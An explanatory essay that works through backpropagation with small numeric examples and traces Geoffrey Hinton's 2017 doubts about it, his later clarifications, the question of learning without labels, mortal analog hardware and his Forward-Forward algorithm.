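# Hinton's Critique of Backpropagation and the Case for Learning Without Labels

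## How backpropagation trains a network, and where labels come in

Backpropagation calculates how much each adjustable number inside a neural network contributes to the network's errors. Jon Cohen, a psychologist at Princeton, said in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) that all of deep learning depends on it. The large language models that came later depend on it too. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, did more than most to make the procedure standard in the 1980s, and in 2017 he unsettled the field by voicing doubts about it. Other researchers worry that neural networks depend too heavily on labels, the right answers that people attach by hand to training examples. These two criticisms concern different parts of the training process, though they are easy to confuse. The simplest way to see the difference is to follow a very small network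 through one round of training.

### Units, weights and the forward pass

A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which holds a single number, its activity. Connections run from the units of one layer to the units of the next, and each has a weight, an adjustable number that corresponds roughly to the strength of a synapse in the brain. To get a unit's activity, the computer multiplies the activity of each unit in the previous layer by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, usually adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. Doing this layer by layer from input to output is called the forward pass. The layers between the input and output are called "hidden" because the data specify the input and the desired output, but not what the units in between should do.

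MIT Technology Review gives the example of a program that spots hot dogs. A 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white picture sets the activities of 10,000 input units. These are followed by a few layers of several thousand units, then two output units, one for "hot dog" and one for "not hot dog". The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. Training requires a way to measure the error and a way to change the weights to reduce it.

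Training tries to lower or raise a quantity called the objective, which is usually called the loss when it measures error. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), the paper that made backpropagation famous, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams defined the error as half the squared difference between each output and its desired value, summed over all outputs and examples.

In *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Hinton described to the writer Martin Ford a crude but workable way to train a network. It nudges one weight, runs some examples, keeps the change if the answers improve and drops it if they don't, then moves to the next weight. Every weight needs its own trial, many times over. Backpropagation gets the same information for all the weights from one forward pass and one backward pass, by computing what each nudge would do instead of trying it. Hinton estimated that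 this is more efficient by a factor equal to the number of weights, or about a billion for a network with a billion weights.

### One backward pass, with numbers

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden unit and one output. In this example, it has no biases and its units are linear, meaning they pass on their totals unchanged. The input is 2. The first weight, from input to hidden unit, is 0.5, and the second, from hidden unit to output, is 3. The target is 1.

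In the forward pass the hidden unit gets 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the output is 1 × 3 = 3. The output is 2 too high, so the loss, half the squared error, is ½ × 2² = 2.

The backward pass starts from that error and uses the chain rule of calculus, by which rates of change along a chain multiply. If the hidden activity changes 2 times as fast as a weight, and the output 3 times as fast as the hidden activity, then the output changes 6 times as fast as the weight. Working down from the top:

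- At the output, the loss changes at a rate of output minus target, 3 − 1 = 2.
- The second weight multiplies a hidden activity of 1, so its gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with it) is 2 × 1 = 2.
- The hidden activity reaches the output through a weight of 3, so the loss changes with it at a rate of 2 × 3 = 6.
- The first weight multiplies an input of 2, so its gradient is 6 × 2 = 12.

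Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.501 confirms the last figure. The output becomes 3.006 and the loss about 2.012, so the loss rises by about twelve times as much as the weight.

Both gradients are positive, so both weights should decrease. With a learning rate (the step size) of 0.01, the first weight falls by 0.12 to 0.38 and the second by 0.02 to 2.98. The output is now about 2.26 and the loss about 0.80. A second step lowers the loss to about 0.33. The steps have to be small because a gradient describes the loss only near the current weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step would have changed the output to −3.92 and raised the loss to about 12.

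Larger networks add two complications. First, a hidden unit normally feeds many units above it, so its rate of change is the sum of what comes back along all those connections. Second, the units are not linear. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one (the example network just multiplies its input by 1.5), so designers apply a nonlinear function in each unit. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, which passes on a positive total and turns a negative one into zero. The backward pass then also multiplies by the slope of that function. Using a rectified hidden unit in the example would not change the result, because its total of 1 is positive and the slope there is 1. If the total had been negative, the slope would have been 0 and that example would not have changed the first weight.

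The procedure saves computation by reusing results. Once the computer has the figure of 6 for the hidden unit, it can find the gradient of each weight feeding that unit with one more multiplication, even if there are thousands of weights. It must store the activities from the forward pass and use each forward weight again on the way back, as it did with the 3. Computers do both easily, but it is unclear whether brains could. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote in their closing paragraph that the procedure as it stood was "not a plausible model of learning in brains".

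### Gradient descent is a separate step

In the example, backpropagation calculated the derivatives 12 and 2, and gradient descent then subtracted a hundredth of each from its weight. People often call the two steps together backpropagation. Reed and Marks (1999) note in *Neural Smithing* that "back-propagation" can mean the calculation of the derivatives or the whole training algorithm built on it, and that other optimisers, such as the conjugate gradient method, can use the same derivatives. In the narrow sense, which is the useful one here, backpropagation supplies the gradient, gradient descent uses it, and together they make up one learning rule, or recipe for changing the weights.

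The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent. The computer draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error on that batch, and repeats with a new batch. Each batch gives only an estimate of the gradient over the whole data set, so a single step may increase the overall error. But each estimate takes little computation, so the computer can take many steps. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* gives the example of a network that learns to read MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), 512 hidden units and 10 outputs, with about 407,000 weights, including biases. After five passes through the images in batches of 128, or about 2,300 updates, it classified 97.0% of unseen digits correctly. Fifteen more passes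 added only 0.7 points.

Training uses batches partly because of hardware limits. Hinton explained in GV's podcast *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought* (2022) that fetching a weight from memory takes so long on present computers that one has to use it on many examples at once to be competitive.

In their 1986 experiments, Rumelhart and colleagues added up the gradients over every example before each weight update, rather than updating after each example or small batch as stochastic gradient descent does. They mentioned updating after each example as an alternative that saves memory. One of their tasks was to tell whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. This requires a hidden layer because no single input gives any evidence about symmetry. A network with two hidden units learned the task after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns.

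### Who invented it

Several people invented backpropagation independently. Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) dates stochastic gradient descent to Robbins and Monro in 1951 and its use on networks of several layers to Shun-Ichi Amari in 1967. It credits Henry Kelley (1960) with a precursor of backpropagation in control theory, Seppo Linnainmaa (1970) with the general method, and Paul Werbos (1982) with the proposal to train neural networks with it. Schmidhuber has long been in a dispute over credit and has accused Hinton of leaving out predecessors, so his emphases need some care, but Hinton agrees that others had the method first. In a 2020 Reddit reply, reprinted in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), Hinton wrote that David Rumelhart had found it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the 1986 group didn't cite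 earlier inventors because it didn't know of them. This is believable, since Linnainmaa's work was a master's thesis in Finnish that hardly anyone cited before the 2010s, according to Liu's essay *The Backstory of Backpropagation*.

Hinton is modest about his part in backpropagation. When Rumelhart first showed him the idea in the early 1980s, Hinton explained why it would not work, partly because it would get stuck in local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves even though better settings exist elsewhere. He then worked on Boltzmann machines, a rival kind of network with a learning rule he found much more beautiful, and returned to backpropagation only when they proved painfully slow, as Liu recounts from interviews with both men. He claims credit for showing that backpropagation learns useful internal representations, and he told Ford that a task about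 family trees convinced him.

That task used two families, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in total and 12 types of relationship. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to produce the person who completes the fact. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the 104 possible facts, and it got the remaining four right. The network received no other information about the people, but one hidden unit learned to represent whether a person was English or Italian, another the person's generation, and another the branch of the family.

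### What counts as a target

The missing aunt was a label in the sense that the experimenters supplied her. But she was also the third term of a fact whose other two terms served as input, and *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) describes the experiment as a toy forerunner of networks that fill in missing words in real sentences. The arithmetic is the same either way, so it doesn't settle whether she was a label.

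Backpropagation needs a target, but a person doesn't have to write it. Suppose a network gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second answer is correct. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, here about 1.61. The backward pass starts from the predicted value minus the actual value for each output, which gives errors of 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. (*Feedforward Neural Networks* gives the same rule for squared error and for yes-or-no targets, with matching output units.) The input might be a photograph and the answers "cat", "dog" and "horse", with "dog" correct because a person labeled the photograph "dog". Or the input might be the words "the cat slept on the" and the answers "mat", "sofa" and "roof", with "sofa" correct because it is the next word in the book. In both cases, the backward pass starts from the same three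 errors and goes down through the layers by the same multiplications.

These ways of learning are named for where the target comes from. In supervised learning, the network learns to predict the labels attached to examples. In unsupervised learning, it learns the structure of data that has no labels. Self-supervised learning is unsupervised learning in which part of the data serves as the target for the rest, as when a network predicts the next word in a text. Hinton has never been comfortable with the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning. He told Ford that the next word is a kind of label, though nobody had to add it, and that it is unclear whether predicting it is supervised or unsupervised.

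The difference is large in practice, though, because labels are expensive and carry little information. Bengio and colleagues observe that a label for one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits, which for a thousand categories is about ten bits per photograph, however detailed the photograph. Text, sound and video supply billions of targets without annotation, so developers now commonly pre-train a network on unlabelled data and then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for the task they want.

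Three things can therefore vary separately: the rule that changes the weights, the objective that the rule serves, and the source of the target.

| Network | Learning rule | Objective | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier | Backpropagation with gradient descent | Raise the probability of the right category | A person's label |
| Language model in pre-training | Backpropagation with gradient descent | Raise the probability of the withheld word | The text itself |
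| Autoencoder, which reproduces its input | Backpropagation with gradient descent | Lower the reconstruction error | The input itself |
| Rosenblatt's perceptron (1958), a one-layer learner | Perceptron rule | Fewer wrong answers | The experimenter |

Language models are trained with backpropagation but without labels, so a shortage of labels is no argument against backpropagation. Replacing backpropagation would not by itself make labels unnecessary either, since the perceptron used labels without it. Hinton made a similar distinction in his interview with Ford. He agreed that a general form of unsupervised learning was among the main remaining obstacles, and added that one form of it is predicting what happens next, which supervised learning algorithms can already do.

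## What Hinton said against backpropagation in 2017, and what he did not say

Hinton's doubts became news in September 2017, when he spoke to Steve LeVine of the news site Axios on the sidelines of an AI conference in Toronto. He was then an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and a researcher at Google. Backpropagation, which he had helped to popularise, was used in most of the recent advances in AI, from photo sorting to Apple's assistant Siri. Axios reported in its headline that an AI pioneer thought "we need to start over".

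Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) reproduced part of LeVine's article, in which Hinton said he was now "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he told LeVine. He thought major further progress would probably take entirely new methods. He quoted Max Planck on science progressing one funeral at a time, and said the future depended on "some graduate student who is deeply suspicious of everything I have said". But other scientists at the conference said backpropagation still had a core role in AI's future.

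*What Neural Nets Really Are*, Briggs's blog post about the interview, quotes another passage, in which Hinton discussed unsupervised learning. LeVine described this as networks becoming intelligent on their own. To get there, Hinton said, "I suspect that means getting rid of back-propagation." Just before this, LeVine had written that backpropagation uses "labels or 'weights'" to represent a photo or a voice. Labels and weights are different, and a reader who took them for synonyms could hardly tell whether Hinton was objecting to the learning rule or to the need for labels.

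### Three claims in one remark

In 2017 Hinton argued, in effect, that the brain does not learn by backpropagation, that learning should not need so many labels, and that researchers should therefore start again. *Challenging the Field* (2017), a news article from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, interprets him as doubting that backpropagation works enough like the human brain. When Ford asked him about the interview the following year, Hinton said he had been talking about the brain. Neither the claim about the brain nor the claim about labels is enough to justify starting again.

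The problem with the argument from labels is that the data itself can supply the target backpropagation needs. Hinton knew this. In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, which Andrew Ng recorded for an online course before Hinton's main paper of late 2017 came out, he named two promising approaches to unsupervised learning. One was the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into a short code and rebuild it. The other was the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes up examples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Hinton called the adversarial network one of the biggest new ideas in deep learning. Backpropagation trains both, so neither would have been promising if unsupervised learning required getting rid of it.

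Ford suggested that children learn mostly by wandering around, without supervision. Hinton replied that the wandering child is trying to predict what happens next, and learns from what does happen whether the prediction was right. If so, everyday experience provides many targets that backpropagation can use.

The argument could still work if some other rule learned more from unlabelled data than backpropagation does. Hinton had some reason to suspect this. He had decided by the early 1990s that most human learning was unsupervised, and the Boltzmann machines he was fond of could learn from unlabelled data without backpropagation. But he also told Ng that he might have misled him by pushing unsupervised learning so hard. He said it would be crucial in the long run, but acknowledged that the successes of the past ten years had come from training with labels, or with the next item in a series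 as the label. On this account, nobody had yet got unsupervised learning to work properly with any learning rule, so there was little basis for blaming backpropagation in particular.

The argument from the brain has a different gap. Even if the brain uses some other learning rule, engineers should switch to it only if it is better for their purposes, and Hinton had already raised the possibility that it is worse. In *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview from around the start of 2017, Robinson asked him how artificial networks compared with the brain. He said the largest trainable networks had about a billion weights, roughly what a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds, and he expected a trillion within five years. He put the brain at about a thousand trillion, though he has given a hundred trillion elsewhere. But he said the artificial networks' learning rule might be better than the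 brain's, in which case a trillion weights could be enough to exceed the brain's abilities. This was an aside in 2017, but in 2023 he came to take it very seriously.

In 2017, the same year he told another interviewer that backpropagation should be thrown away, Hinton told Ng that the brain probably has something "quite close" to it, if not exactly the same. He thought that if the algorithm is really good, evolution could have found a way to implement it, since evolution produced cells that turn into eyeballs or teeth. He called it silly of neuroscientists to dismiss the idea as implausible.

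In his interview with Ford, Hinton said that if the brain doesn't use backpropagation, whatever it does use would be an interesting candidate for artificial systems. This form of the inference holds up. It is a good reason for some people to look for another learning rule, but not for anyone to stop using backpropagation in the meantime.

### How others took it

The scientists whom WPI interviewed mostly welcomed the challenge. Carolina Ruiz, who works on machine learning for medicine, first thought Hinton was undermining his own achievements, then decided he was warning the field against concentrating on one approach. Jacob Whitehill, who taught a course on deep learning, thought Hinton meant that the next level of AI would need something fundamentally new, not that existing AI would break down. He agreed that a robot able to joke and hold an involved conversation would require a shift away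 from backpropagation. That prediction has not held for conversation, since chatbots trained with backpropagation can now do it.

David Cyganski, who ran the robotics programme, raised a more lasting problem. He said that nobody can train a network on everything it will encounter, or count on what it will do with an input unlike any of its training examples. In WPI's example, a network trained on hundreds of cat pictures might misidentify a person in costume cat ears. This is a real problem, but it isn't specific to backpropagation. A network trained on the same pictures by some other rule would have the same problem, though it might do better or worse.

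Joseph Beck speculated that Hinton had brought up backpropagation because he was working on an alternative. Hinton declined in two emails to say whether this was true.

Briggs, a statistician, was unimpressed for the opposite reason. His simplest possible network multiplies an input of 7 by a weight of 2 to get 14, and he pointed out that the result is the same whether the 2 came from backpropagation or from anywhere else. He argued that larger networks differ only in complexity, so no change of learning rule could ever make one intelligent. He was right that a trained network computes the same thing however its weights were found. But the learning rule still matters, because it determines which weights the network ends up with and how much data and computing it takes to find them. Whether the resulting network is intelligent is a separate question, which Hinton's remarks did not address.

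In *Deep Learning*, a critique from early 2018, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the approach might be nearing its limits and that leading figures such as Hinton had begun to imply as much. He cited the 2017 paper on "capsules" that Hinton had published with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst. A capsule is a group of units that together describe one feature's position, orientation and colour. A capsule for a mouth and a capsule for a nose each predict the position and angle of the whole face, and if the predictions agree, the network treats them as parts of one face. Hinton told Ng he hoped capsules would let networks generalise from much less data and cope with changes of viewpoint without being trained on every view.

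Hinton's work on capsules shows that he was dissatisfied with the networks of the time, but not that he had given up on deep learning, because he still planned to train capsules with labels and backpropagation. Capsules changed how activity moves up through the network. In September 2017 he admitted to MIT Technology Review that they didn't work yet, which he called "just a temporary annoyance". His complaint in that interview was that most conferences consist of minor variations, when people should be asking what is really deficient in current methods and concentrating on that.

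### What he said about gradient descent from 2018 to 2022

Hinton told Ford in a 2018 interview that his criticism of backpropagation had been about understanding the brain. It had become common to report that he had rejected backpropagation, and sometimes deep learning too, but he said the context "wasn't properly reported". He did not mean that people should throw out backpropagation, which he said was the mainstay of all the deep learning that worked. To stop using it "would be crazy", he said, though other algorithms might well turn out to work too.

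His explanation is plausible but incomplete. Ford let his interviewees revise their words, so this is a considered statement, whereas Hinton made the remarks to Axios in a conversation on the sidelines of a conference. The explanation also fits his priorities. On the GV podcast in 2022, he agreed with his hosts that he cared much more about the brain than about getting computers to classify things, and described good learning algorithms as a side effect. But the line about unsupervised learning, as LeVine reported it, concerned artificial networks. Hinton was probably speaking about machines for at least part of the conversation, and stated a hunch about the future more strongly than he was later willing to defend.

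In October 2020, Hinton told Karen Hao in an interview for MIT Technology Review, *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), "I do believe deep learning is going to be able to do everything." He said this would require quite a few conceptual breakthroughs, especially in getting big patterns of neural activity to carry out reasoning, and a massive increase in scale. He compared the 175 billion weights in GPT-3, then the best-known large language model, with about 100 trillion synapses in the brain. His example of a breakthrough was the transformer, the 2017 network design on which GPT-3 is based. It changed how a network processes words but kept the same learning rule.

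In his talk with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, published in February as AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), Hinton separated the engineering from the biology more clearly than he ever had before. He said research had fairly clearly established that stochastic gradient descent on a lot of parameters makes "amazing things" happen, such as writing whole stories, translating between languages, and solving integrals about as well as specialised algebra software. But this did not show that the brain uses backpropagation. He had spent a long time trying to work out how it could and still didn't think it impossible, but he was "beginning to think it's probably not" what the brain does. His view on this point had changed a lot since he spoke to Ng, while his confidence in the method as engineering had grown.

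Two months later, on the GV podcast, he described the basic scientific problem as how a big network of neurons learns, and said, "I think we basically solved that problem, which is stochastic gradient descent." This need not contradict what he had told Hanson, because gradient descent and backpropagation are separate steps, and a brain could adjust its synapses to reduce some error while estimating the gradient in another way. Hinton also dismissed the arguments about local minima, which had once helped to put him off backpropagation, as "basically rubbish". He saw no roadblocks for deep learning, which still worked better whenever people scaled it up. Asked what he most hoped to see happen in AI in his lifetime, he said it had already happened when people realised that learning by stochastic gradient descent works.

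### The limits he did assert

Hinton never said in these years that deep learning had failed or that gradient descent did not work. The limit he mentioned most often was the amount of data neural networks need. He told Robinson that there might be much better types of network that could learn from far less data, and he told Hao that neural networks cope surprisingly well with little data but that "people are even better".

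With Hanson he turned this into a contrast between two kinds of efficiency. Backpropagation is very good at storing a lot of information in few weights. A few billion weights are enough to translate moderately well among 50 languages, and by his estimate that is about the number of synapses in one voxel, the smallest block of tissue that a brain scan distinguishes. He would expect a brain to need several voxels for the same knowledge. But he thought brains are better at learning a lot from each experience, because an animal has plenty of synapses and gathering data might get it killed. On this view, the brain's learning rule could be worse than backpropagation for a company that can train on the whole internet, but better for a robot that has to learn from a few tries.

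Hinton had found that backpropagation still worked when a network had, like the brain, far more connections than training examples. He estimated that a person has at least 10,000 synapses for every time the eyes fix on something in a lifetime. To roughly match that ratio, he trained a network with about half a billion weights on the 60,000 digits of MNIST. He explained that the network very quickly stops making errors on the training images, so it stops learning before the training does much harm. MNIST is an easy test, and the result doesn't show whether the network learned as much from each image as a person would.

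Hinton also saw limits in the design of networks and the machines they run on. On the GV podcast he singled out fast weights, an extra set of weights that change and fade quickly, and so hold a short-term memory. He had given his first talk on them in 1973, and he thought the field had hardly explored them. Present computers are poorly suited to fast weights, which would differ from one example to the next and so rule out training in batches. Giving up batches makes training about ten times slower, he said, which is enough to make the approach uncompetitive. None of this is an objection to training the ordinary, slow weights by gradient descent.

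Hinton did keep looking for another learning rule, mainly because of the brain. At the end of their talk, Hanson said there must be other learning algorithms for some young postdoc to find. In 2017 Hinton had hoped a graduate student would do it, but now he said it might be a very old researcher hoping to "get lucky one more time". He published a candidate of his own by the end of the year in which they spoke.

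## The case for a different learning rule: the Forward-Forward algorithm and analog hardware

Hinton presented his proposed learning rule, the Forward-Forward algorithm, in December 2022 at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. It trains a network with two forward passes and no backward pass. He hoped it would help explain how the brain learns, and he also had an engineering argument for it. Backpropagation works well on the digital computers that nearly everyone uses now, but Hinton thinks some future computers should be analog machines that are very cheap, use little power and differ slightly from one another. Backpropagation is poorly suited to such machines.

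### What backpropagation demands of a machine

The backward pass can work out what a small change to a weight would do only if it has an exact model of the forward pass. In the two-weight network of the first section, it multiplied the output error by 3 because the second weight was exactly 3. If the network were a physical circuit and that weight had drifted to 2.5, multiplying by 3 would give the wrong gradient. Hinton told Radical Ventures, an investment firm in which he has a stake, that backpropagation needs a perfect model of the forward pass, and that only energy-hungry digital hardware provides one. TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* quotes a related point from his paper, that backpropagation stops working if any part of the forward pass is a black box, unless someone first learns a model of the box whose gradients a computer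 can calculate.

Backpropagation also has to store activities and send the error back through the forward weights, which is easy only on a digital computer. According to *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* (Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues, 2026), a circuit that carries signals in one direction needs two-way access to the array of weights, duplicate signal converters or a separately written second copy of the weights.

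Hinton's third complaint is that a system watching a video has to keep taking in new frames, but backpropagation would make it stop and run the network backwards.

None of this is a problem for a company that trains a language model in a data centre. Its chips compute exactly as specified and have plenty of memory, and training can pause for the backward pass because the text is stored. The engineering case for Forward-Forward therefore depends on whether anyone should want analog hardware.

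### Mortal computation

Hinton had described such a machine on the GV podcast that April. He expected the world to end up with two types of computer. The familiar type is immortal because, if one breaks, its owner can load the same program or weights onto another. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes the definition from the Forward-Forward paper, "The knowledge does not die when the hardware dies." In a mortal computer, the weights are useful only on the device that learned them. Hinton wanted immortal computers for banking, where mistakes are costly. His example of a mortal one was a toaster that can discuss what kind of bread you have and how long it has been in the fridge. That would take something like GPT-3 on a chip that costs two dollars and runs on a few watts.

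Analog hardware saves power by multiplying and adding with voltages and currents, without moving the weights. A digital chip computes a unit's total by fetching each weight from memory, multiplying and adding. In an analog array, each weight is stored as the conductance of a physical component such as a memristor. Conductance is how easily the component lets current through, and a memristor's conductance changes with a voltage pulse and then holds its value. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) builds on two laws of physics. By Ohm's law, the current through a component is the voltage times the conductance, so if the voltage represents an incoming activity, the current is activity times weight. By Kirchhoff's law, currents that meet in one wire add up. For example, if 0.2 volts drives a memristor of 50 microsiemens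 and 0.1 volts drives one of 100, each passes 10 microamps and the shared wire carries 20, which is the weighted sum.

Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, also appeal to thermodynamics, which sets a minimum energy for processing information. Current chips use far more than that minimum, so it hardly constrains them. The energy used to move weights seems a better reason to expect savings.

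When hardware uses its physics directly, no two devices behave alike. Manufacturers now spend heavily to make every chip of a given model do the same thing, and Hinton would drop that requirement. He imagined growing chips instead of fabricating them, and compared them to plants in pots of the same shape, whose root balls have the same outline but differ in every detail. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) treats this variation as inseparable from efficiency, because hardware gains efficiency by using its natural physics, which varies from one device to the next.

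Nobody can run backpropagation in the ordinary way on a chip whose exact properties are unknown. Nudging one weight at a time, the method from the first section, would still work because it needs no model of the chip, but it is far too slow for a large network. TechTalks notes that reinforcement learning, the usual fallback when backpropagation is impossible, becomes slow and unstable with millions of weights. Hinton wanted something between these methods and backpropagation. He wrote in the abstract of his talk, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2022), that his algorithm scales much better than reinforcement learning and doesn't require units to pass derivatives back or remember their activities.

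Mortality has a serious drawback. A company that wants a billion digital devices to do something can train one and copy its weights to the rest. On mortal hardware, a weight is an adjustment to one particular connection with its own quirks, so the same number would have a different effect on another chip. "It's like having a billion toddlers," Hinton told Radical Ventures, since each device has to learn from examples.

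One device can teach another through a process called distillation. Both devices receive the same input, and the second adjusts its weights until its outputs match those of the first. This works even if the two are wired differently, because only the outputs have to correspond. The second device also learns more this way than it would from labels alone. A label might be just "dog", while the first device's output might be 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for wolf and 0.1 for cat, which also gives information about what dogs resemble. But distillation has to transfer knowledge one example at a time. In the abstract of a Cambridge lecture, printed in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Hinton called this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

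Today's analog chips are only partly mortal. Engineers can train a network on a digital computer and write the weights into memristors by program-and-verify, which means pulsing a component, reading it, and repeating until it reaches the wanted value. Renaudineau and colleagues explain that this is a poor way to learn because it consumes a lot of energy, wears out the components and usually needs more than a volt. Those drawbacks may be acceptable for a device that learns once at the factory. The argument for a new learning rule is stronger for a device that has to keep learning during use, such as a medical sensor that adapts to one patient and should keep that patient's data local.

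Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist interviewed by TechTalks, raised a different objection. He said that a learning procedure that can run on hardware of unknown detail is still software separate from hardware. In animals, the genome shapes neural connections long before any experience, so much of the network's structure comes from growth. If he is right, growing a useful chip would require designing the growth process as well as a good learning rule, and Hinton's toaster, which starts out "remarkably stupid", might stay that way for a long time.

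### How Forward-Forward trains a layer

Backpropagation adjusts a whole network to reduce one error at its output. Forward-Forward instead trains each layer to be very active on real data and less active on fake data, an objective the layer can measure on its own. Synced's *Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward Algorithm Charts a New Path for Neural Networks* (2022) traces the idea to Boltzmann machines, which Hinton has long favoured, and to noise contrastive estimation, a statistical method that models data by learning to tell it from noise.

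Training takes two passes. The positive pass uses real examples and the negative pass uses fake ones, called negative data. In both passes, each layer does the following:

1. It computes its activities in the usual way, with rectified linear units.
2. It squares the activities and adds them up. Hinton calls the result the layer's goodness.
3. It subtracts a fixed threshold from the goodness and puts the result through the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This is the layer's estimate of the probability that the example is real.
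4. It changes its own weights, to raise that probability in the positive pass and to lower it in the negative pass.
5. It rescales its activities to a standard length and hands them to the next layer, which repeats the procedure.

*NetworkFF* (2025) gives the probability as σ(Σ*y*² − θ), where the *y*s are the activities, θ is the threshold and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Other measures of goodness are possible. *Graph Neural Networks Go Forward-Forward* (2023) explains that squares were chosen because they take little computation and have simple derivatives.

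### One weight change, with numbers

Suppose a layer has three units and a threshold of 3. The network receives the same handwritten 7 twice, once with the correct label and once with the label "1".

| | Positive pass (7 labelled "7") | Negative pass (7 labelled "1") |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Goodness | 1 + 4 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Goodness minus threshold | 2 | −1 |
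| Probability that the example is real | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The layer is already right about both examples, but it could be surer. In the positive pass, training raises the logarithm of the probability *p*. That logarithm rises with the goodness at a rate of 1 − *p*, the goodness rises with a unit's activity at a rate of twice the activity, and the activity rises with a weight at a rate equal to the input on that connection. Multiplying these together gives the rule:

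weight change = learning rate × 2 × (1 − *p*) × unit's activity × input

The aim in the negative pass is to raise the logarithm of 1 − *p*, so −*p* replaces 1 − *p* in the weight update and active connections get weaker.

In this example, the learning rate is 0.1 and each input to the second unit is 0.5 when it is on. The input for the label "7" is on only in the positive pass, so its weight rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.12 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.024. The input for the label "1" is on only in the negative pass, so its weight falls by 0.1 × 2 × 0.27 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.027. A pixel in the drawing of the 7 is on in both passes, so its weight rises by 0.024 and falls by 0.027, a net change of −0.003. The unit therefore responds more strongly when the drawing and label match, though its response to the drawing itself barely changes.

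The first of these three changes alone would raise the unit's activity in the positive pass from 2 to 2.012 and the layer's probability from 0.881 to 0.886. The third unit is inactive in both passes, so none of its weights change.

The rule uses only information available within the layer. The factor with *p* is the same for every connection in the layer, and the other two factors are the activities at the two ends of the connection. The chain rule still appears, but only inside one layer. Mukherjee (2023) comments in the code of *Using the Forward-Forward Algorithm for Image Classification*, a worked example for the Keras software library, that this doesn't technically count as backpropagation because no gradient goes to an earlier layer. Hinton replaced the objective and the way of finding the gradient but kept the small downhill steps of gradient descent, so even his own alternative was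 some way from throwing everything away and starting again.

### Why each layer rescales its activities

Without the fifth step, the second layer would have almost nothing to learn. The length of a list of activities is the square root of its goodness, so (1, 2, 0) has a length of 2.24 and (1, 1, 0) a length of 1.41. Once the first layer has learned its task, it would send the second layer longer lists for real examples than for fake ones. The second layer could then tell them apart by length alone, without discovering any new features.

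Dividing each list by its own length removes this shortcut. The two lists become (0.45, 0.89, 0) and (0.71, 0.71, 0), both of length 1. The second layer now has to use the proportions between the units, which *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) calls the relative information. Each layer uses the size of its activity for its own learning and passes on only these proportions.

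### Labels and negative data

The network has no output layer to compare with a target, so the label goes into the input. MNIST images have blank borders, and Hinton wrote the label as ten pixels in a corner of each image, one for each digit, with only the correct one switched on. To make a negative example, he switched on a wrong pixel instead. Since the drawing is the same in both cases, the layers can separate positive from negative examples only by learning which labels go with which drawings.

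To classify a new digit, the network tries all ten labels, adds up the goodness over its layers each time, and picks the label with the highest total. This takes ten forward passes, while an ordinary classifier needs one. Hinton left the first layer out of the total, according to *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023), but Mukherjee's code includes it.

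In this form, Forward-Forward is supervised learning. It needs as many labels as backpropagation does, and the wrong labels can be generated only because the right ones are known. Hinton also tried a version without labels, which uses simple masks to turn real images into negative ones. For example, an image that joins the top of one digit to the bottom of another has convincing pen strokes but is not a digit, so a layer that rejects it must have learned something about whole shapes. The user has to design negatives that teach the layers something useful, because the layers will learn only superficial clues from negatives that are too easy to spot.

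The network could also generate its own negative data. Hinton suggested to Radical Ventures that a brain might do this during sleep, running the positive pass by day and the negative pass at night. Forward-Forward can learn from a continuous stream such as video only if the negative passes can be postponed, because running one between every two frames would interrupt the stream much as a backward pass does.

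### The first results

Hinton's main test was MNIST, which he had described on the GV podcast as the fruit fly of machine learning. He said a learning algorithm that fails on it should arouse suspicion, so success on it is a modest requirement. TechTalks reports that he used four layers of 2,000 rectified linear units each. After 60 passes through the training images, the Forward-Forward network misread 1.36% of the test digits. Backpropagation needed about 20 passes to do similarly well. With the learning rate doubled, Forward-Forward reached an error of 1.40% in 40 passes.

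He also tried CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Synced called the results competitive with backpropagation but gave no figures. Hinton was more guarded, writing that the algorithm did not generalise quite as well on several of his toy problems, and so was "unlikely to replace backpropagation for applications where power is not an issue". He thought it might be better than backpropagation as a model of learning in the cortex and for use on very low-power analog hardware. He left open how well it would scale to large networks.

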